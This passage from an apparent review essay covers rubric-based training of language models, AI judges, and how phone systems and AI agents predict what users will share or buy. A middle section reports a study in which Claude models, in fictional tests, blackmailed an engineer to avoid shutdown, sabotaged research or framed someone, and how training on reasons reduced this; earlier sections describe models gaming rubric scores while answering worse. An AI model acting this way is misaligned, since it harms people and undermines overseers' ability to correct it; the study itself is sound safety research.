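One study measured the training judge's errors by having three stronger AI judges check criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

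Using a better judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong judges compare answers from before and after training with the better judge. The judges chose the trained model's answers on 86% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

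About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was on criteria that check whether an answer contains something, and only 9% on criteria that check for errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they haven't shown this imbalance caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate physicians' criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

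The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge rate the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. Their full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the main decision to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and improved the score on the detailed criteria.

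Grouping reduces the problem in the bicarbonate example without removing it. Suppose the dose, the explanation of the partial correction and the warning form one group, with a weight of 2.6, and the other four criteria form another, with a weight of 2.7. The answer without a safe dose still scores higher, by 51% to 49%, because points from one group can make up for failing the other. The designer needs to make any essential requirement a hard constraint, like the rule that a flight must land before the meeting.

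The damage also varied by subject. In medicine, two AI judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, but in writing both strongly preferred the trained model's. No physicians judged the finished answers in these comparisons, so the results depend on AI judges that may share the same biases.

Varying the criteria during training helps somewhat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's scores from the training judge and from a stronger judge. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step made it harder for the model to rely on one trick. In the last third of training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. The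 stronger judge's scores still fell from their peak, so a developer would also need to know when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues' stress condition requires a score to keep tracking human judgement in harder conditions. Testing for it would reveal this decline only if the tests were repeated as the model changed.

### Judges that disagree

Evidence is mixed on how reliably AI judges apply written criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts about research reports, with a kappa of 0.53. They agreed least about the best system's reports. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests software specifications, an AI judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). The tasks may explain the difference, since checking whether a specification includes a requirement is probably easier than checking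 whether a report covers a topic well.

Agreement among AI judges can be misleading. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubric wording made AI judges agree more with one another, but no more with people. AI judges may also be too generous. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), they marked criteria as met in 56–63% of cases, while human judges did so in 47%.

When a judge assesses several criteria at once, its verdict on one can depend on what the others are. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this effect, which resembles the attraction effect in shoppers. Judging each criterion separately would avoid this interference but would require more calls to the judge.

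### Rubrics for one person

Most of these rubrics describe what an expert would want in an answer. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead learn a rubric for each user from that user's past writing. A language model proposes criteria, and the system keeps those that the past writing satisfies consistently. The system then trains the model to propose criteria that distinguish the user's own text from AI imitations. A new text's score is the share of the criteria it meets, all weighted equally.

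This filter removes incidental details, such as a phrase the user used only once, but it can also remove preferences that depend on context. Suppose someone writes short, blunt emails to colleagues and long, warm ones to family. If a criterion has to hold for every past email, neither "keeps it short" nor "writes warmly" passes. The rubric would keep only what the two kinds of email have in common, perhaps little more than a sign-off. A criterion such as "keeps it short when writing to colleagues" could pass, but only if the language model proposed it.

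Users can also write criteria themselves. In experiments with *iRULER* (2026), a tool for revising text, people found flaws in their own rubrics when they applied them to samples of writing, and then rewrote the rubrics. The researchers connect this with "criteria drift", the tendency of evaluators to add, split and revise criteria as they use them. An agent should therefore let its principal test a rubric on a few real options before relying on it, and expect the rubric to change.

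### Teaching reasons instead of examples

Developers can also train a model on the reasons for an action. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this on a problem with its Claude models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of tests.

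The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

A quite different training set consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice but never has to act on its own. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader set of automated checks, where training on cases like the test had brought little improvement.

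An especially important step in preparing the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they tested mainly Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

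These experiments concern the model's own conduct, so they bear only indirectly on how an agent should represent a user. Blackmail is wrong whoever the agent works for, but choosing the right flight requires knowing what the traveller wants. Developers also train general principles into a model, whereas a user usually explains their wishes in a prompt. Still, the results suggest that reasons can guide a model in situations that examples don't cover. If a traveller writes "no overnight flights, because I can't sleep sitting up", the agent has grounds to consider an overnight flight with a flat bed. A list of past bookings would not give it those grounds. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether agents use such explanations well.

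## Evidence from phone permissions, data sharing and shopping agents

A smartphone's operating system decides thousands of times a day whether an app may read its owner's location, text messages or call history. The owner can't approve every request, so the system needs a rule to predict their choices. Older Android phones allowed everything the owner had accepted when installing the app. Newer ones prompt the owner the first time an app requests a type of data, then reuse the answer. But someone who shares their location with a map app while driving may not want the app to track them in the background.

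In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how well such rules match people's wishes. In early 2016, 131 people used modified Android phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked its owner whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. People wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests they were shown.

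About half the participants (53%) refused nearly everything or allowed nearly everything. The other 47% gave varied answers, influenced by whether the app was visible at the time. The table shows how often each rule matched the answers of the median participant in each group.

| Rule | Everyone | People who varied | People who rarely varied | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 25% | 44% | 6% | 0 |
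| Ask once per app and type of data | 85% | 64% | 93% | 12 |
| Ask again if the app's visibility changes | 83% | 64% | 93% | 16 |
| Classifier trained on 12 answers | 97% | about 80% | nearly 100% | 12 |

The classifier is a statistical model that predicts each answer from the circumstances of the request. It correctly predicted 96.8% of decisions, which cut the error rate from 15.4% to 3.2%, a nearly five-fold reduction (four-fold in the paper's abstract). But it was still wrong about one time in five for people whose answers varied. The overall accuracy is high partly because half the participants were easy to predict.

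### What the phone needed to know

The classifier used the type of data, the time of day and whether the requesting app was visible. It also used two records of the person's past refusals. One covered requests by the same app for the same data, and the other covered requests made while the same app was on screen, since people may be more guarded when using a banking app than when playing a game. Both records accounted for whether the requesting app was visible.

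The refusal records improved accuracy most. An earlier version of the classifier was right about 84% of the time with only the basic facts about each request, and 92% of the time with the records added. Adding data on habits, such as how people locked their phones and browsed the web, made almost no difference. Asking one training question about each new combination of circumstances produced the final accuracy of 96.8%.

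Asking again when an app's visibility changed did not improve the simple rule, despite requiring more questions. This is probably because the rule still copies a single answer in each situation, and that answer may be unusual. The classifier uses several of the person's answers as well as other people's, and its success is evidence for context-conditional scoring.

The phones recorded a sensitive request about every six seconds, which limits how often a system can prompt the user. After 12 answers, the classifier made low-confidence decisions for only 10 of the 131 people. For those ten, an average of 18% of decisions were low-confidence, so asking about each one could mean a prompt every 34 seconds. These people would have been interrupted most, but they also most needed to be asked, because the classifier's median accuracy for them was only 60%. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest limiting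 the prompts for such people and accepting more mistakes.

### When refusing has consequences

The 2016 answers had no effect on the apps, so people lost nothing by refusing. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (2018), Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues ran a classifier on 37 people's phones for a week and enforced its decisions. To stop apps from crashing, the phones gave them harmless substitutes for the data they were denied. An app denied the microphone, for example, received a recording of whale song.

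The contextual classifier matched people's preferences 95% of the time, compared with 80% for asking once. This is better evidence than the 2016 result because the decisions affected the participants, though the trial was small and short.

People refused only 24% of requests in the live trial, compared with 60% in the 2016 study. They may have been more willing to share because a refusal could stop an app from working properly. The two studies also had different participants and covered different types of data, which may explain part of the gap. An agent that learned from the 2016 answers alone might still refuse far more than its principal would want in practice.

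### What people let an AI agent share

Phone apps request a short list of data types, but an AI agent might need anything from a passport scan to a child's name. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. In written scenarios such as planning a trip or filing taxes, participants could tell the assistant to always share a piece of data, share it this time but ask again, refuse this time but ask again, or never share it.

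People's answers depended on the subject of the request. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but 22% of those about finance. Their answers also varied within a subject. For travel, they chose "always share" for 44% of requests involving a calendar but 18% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

About 85% of participants either allowed every request about entertainment or refused every one, and about as many did so for smart-home devices. Only 32–44% did so for shopping, finance or travel, where a mistake is likely to cost more.

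People also tended to agree with one another. In about 70% of pairs who saw the same requests, the two people made similar choices for at least 60% of the data types. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most answers were "yes". *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data, emphasises how much people differed and how much each person's answers depended on context. Both descriptions can be true, because people can agree about sharing their hobbies and disagree about sharing their bank details.

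### Predicting what people would share

Wu and colleagues tried to predict these answers in two ways. In one, a language model was given the person's past answers and facts about them, such as age and how much they valued privacy. In the other, a separate system looked for people who had given similar answers. The table shows each method's accuracy when it decided every request and when it decided only those it was most confident about.

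| Information used | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy when confident | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own history | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Similar people's answers | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The combined model's accuracy of 94.4% applies to about a quarter of requests, and the other 74.1% would go back to the person. Combining the methods added little accuracy, since the model that used only the person's own history was less than one percentage point worse on the full set.

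With no past answers from the person, the combined model was right 66.9% of the time. Sharing everything would have been slightly more accurate, at 69%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were "always share". With answers from one to four past queries, the model's accuracy rose to 77.7%. An agent can therefore learn a lot from a few questions, but has little basis for deciding alone before it asks any.

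Wu and colleagues also scored the model only on requests that people had answered with "always" or "never", which excluded the two "ask me next time" answers. People chose one of those two about 55% of the time when the data was necessary for the task. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how the model would handle the requests that people most wanted to decide for themselves.

One participant's results illustrate the risk of pooling a person's answers across topics. This person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and smart-home devices, but not about social life, finance or shopping. The model predicted their answers correctly only 49% of the time. The researchers suspect that it was given more answers about one group of topics and applied them to the other. Estimating each topic separately might have worked better, but would have required more answers.

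### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent can ask the person when it is unsure. If the combined model decides 100 requests by itself, it gets about 15 wrong. If it decides only the 26 it is most confident about, and the person answers the other 74 correctly, one or two decisions are wrong. That prevents about 13 mistakes, or one for every five to six questions the person answers. For a trip that requires eight pieces of data, the person would have to answer about six questions.

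Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose sharing something the principal wanted to keep private costs 10 points, withholding something they would have shared costs 2, and asking costs 1. If the chance that they would refuse is q, the average costs are:

- Share: 10q
- Withhold: 2(1 − q)
- Ask: 1

The agent should share if q is below 10%, ask if it is between 10% and 50%, and withhold if it is above 50%. If the principal is in a meeting and a question subtracts 2 points, the agent should never ask. It should then share if q is below about 17% and withhold otherwise.

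This is an ordinary expected-utility calculation with asking as one of the actions, so a scalar utility function can include it. But allowing questions changes the comparison between a fixed rule and context-specific judgement. A simple rule can perform well if it handles the routine cases and leaves the doubtful ones to the principal's judgement. An agent with a set of utility functions can do the same by asking when the functions disagree. Researchers therefore need to compare methods at the same number of questions, as in the phone study's comparison at 12 questions, because otherwise an agent that asked about everything would perform best.

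People also make mistakes when they answer these questions. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they thought the task required it. Frequent prompts can make this worse, because people get used to them and stop paying attention. An agent that asks to share a phone number with a shop should therefore also explain why the shop needs it.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether they could undo an action. This is a good reason for an agent to ask more readily before sharing data, which nobody can take back, than before adding a calendar event. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets up a comparison of three approaches over 18 actions in a simulated day. People either approve every action, let the assistant ask when it is unsure,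 or set standing rules in advance. Standing rules reduce interruptions, but people have to write them before they know the details of each case.

### Why shopping agents fail

A shopping agent has to find out what the buyer wants as well as what it may share. The payments company Visa (2026) published a test in which 22 AI models each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times. Overall, the models failed 42.8% of the attempts. The best models passed 82.2% of theirs and the worst passed 28.9%.

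*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, a *Fortune* article by Roberts (2026), describes a test in which another AI agent played the buyer. The buyer had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. For example, it might need a television that worked with a child's gaming console, supported the Dolby Vision video format and came with a 30-day return window. To pass, the shopping agent had to uncover every need and then either buy a suitable product or correctly decide not to buy anything.

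Visa's announcement gives a single figure, 54%, for failed attempts that ended in a purchase. This combines cases where the agent knew the buyer's needs but chose a product that didn't meet them with cases where it never discovered all the needs. Some of those purchases may have suited the buyer, because a lucky guess counted as a failure. The test did not cover checkout, payment or placing the order.

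The five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of attempts, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. This suggests asking good questions helps, but some link was inevitable because uncovering the needs was also a condition of passing. Models were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence that an agent will buy the right thing next time.

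*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to separating the causes. It has 662 tasks based on real Amazon products. Some of the buyer's requirements are in the request and some are in a stored profile, while the agent can learn others only by asking. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, found a suitable product in 57.1% of tasks.

GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the request, but only 70% of those in the profile and 71% of those it had to ask about. Almost every model read the profile, so the difficulty was mostly in using it. Asking didn't guarantee success either, since GPT-5.4 asked the buyer something in every task. Opus asked in at most about a fifth of tasks, but still met 69% of the requirements that only a question would reveal. Products that fit the rest of a request must often meet unstated needs by chance, which is a good argument for Visa's rule against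 lucky guesses.

Other failures had little to do with understanding the buyer's preferences. Models did worst on requirements that they had to check in customer reviews, such as whether a charger works with the phone lying down. Du and colleagues examined 376 failed checks of this kind in which the agent had recommended a product. In about half, the agent had no review text for that product, and in most of the others, the review text lacked the necessary evidence. Like Visa's test, this one left out checkout and payment. It also did not require the agents to navigate a website.

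### Field studies and written scenarios

Only a field study could have shown that phones receive a sensitive request every six seconds, or that people refused far fewer requests when refusals took effect. Field studies also include situations a researcher might not think of, in their real proportions. A method that is right in 97% of a researcher's scenarios could do much worse in daily life if difficult cases are common there.

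Scenarios let researchers put the same request to many people and include rare or dangerous requests without exposing anyone's real personal data. Wu and colleagues decided in advance which data each task needed, so they could tell when people agreed to share too much. The phone studies recorded what people wanted but had no comparable way to check whether people's answers were wise.

Researchers could use the 2016 phone study's method with shopping agents. Once a day, an agent would pick something it had just bought or shared and ask its principal whether they would have done the same. It could ask again a month later to find out whether the principal still agreed after using the product.
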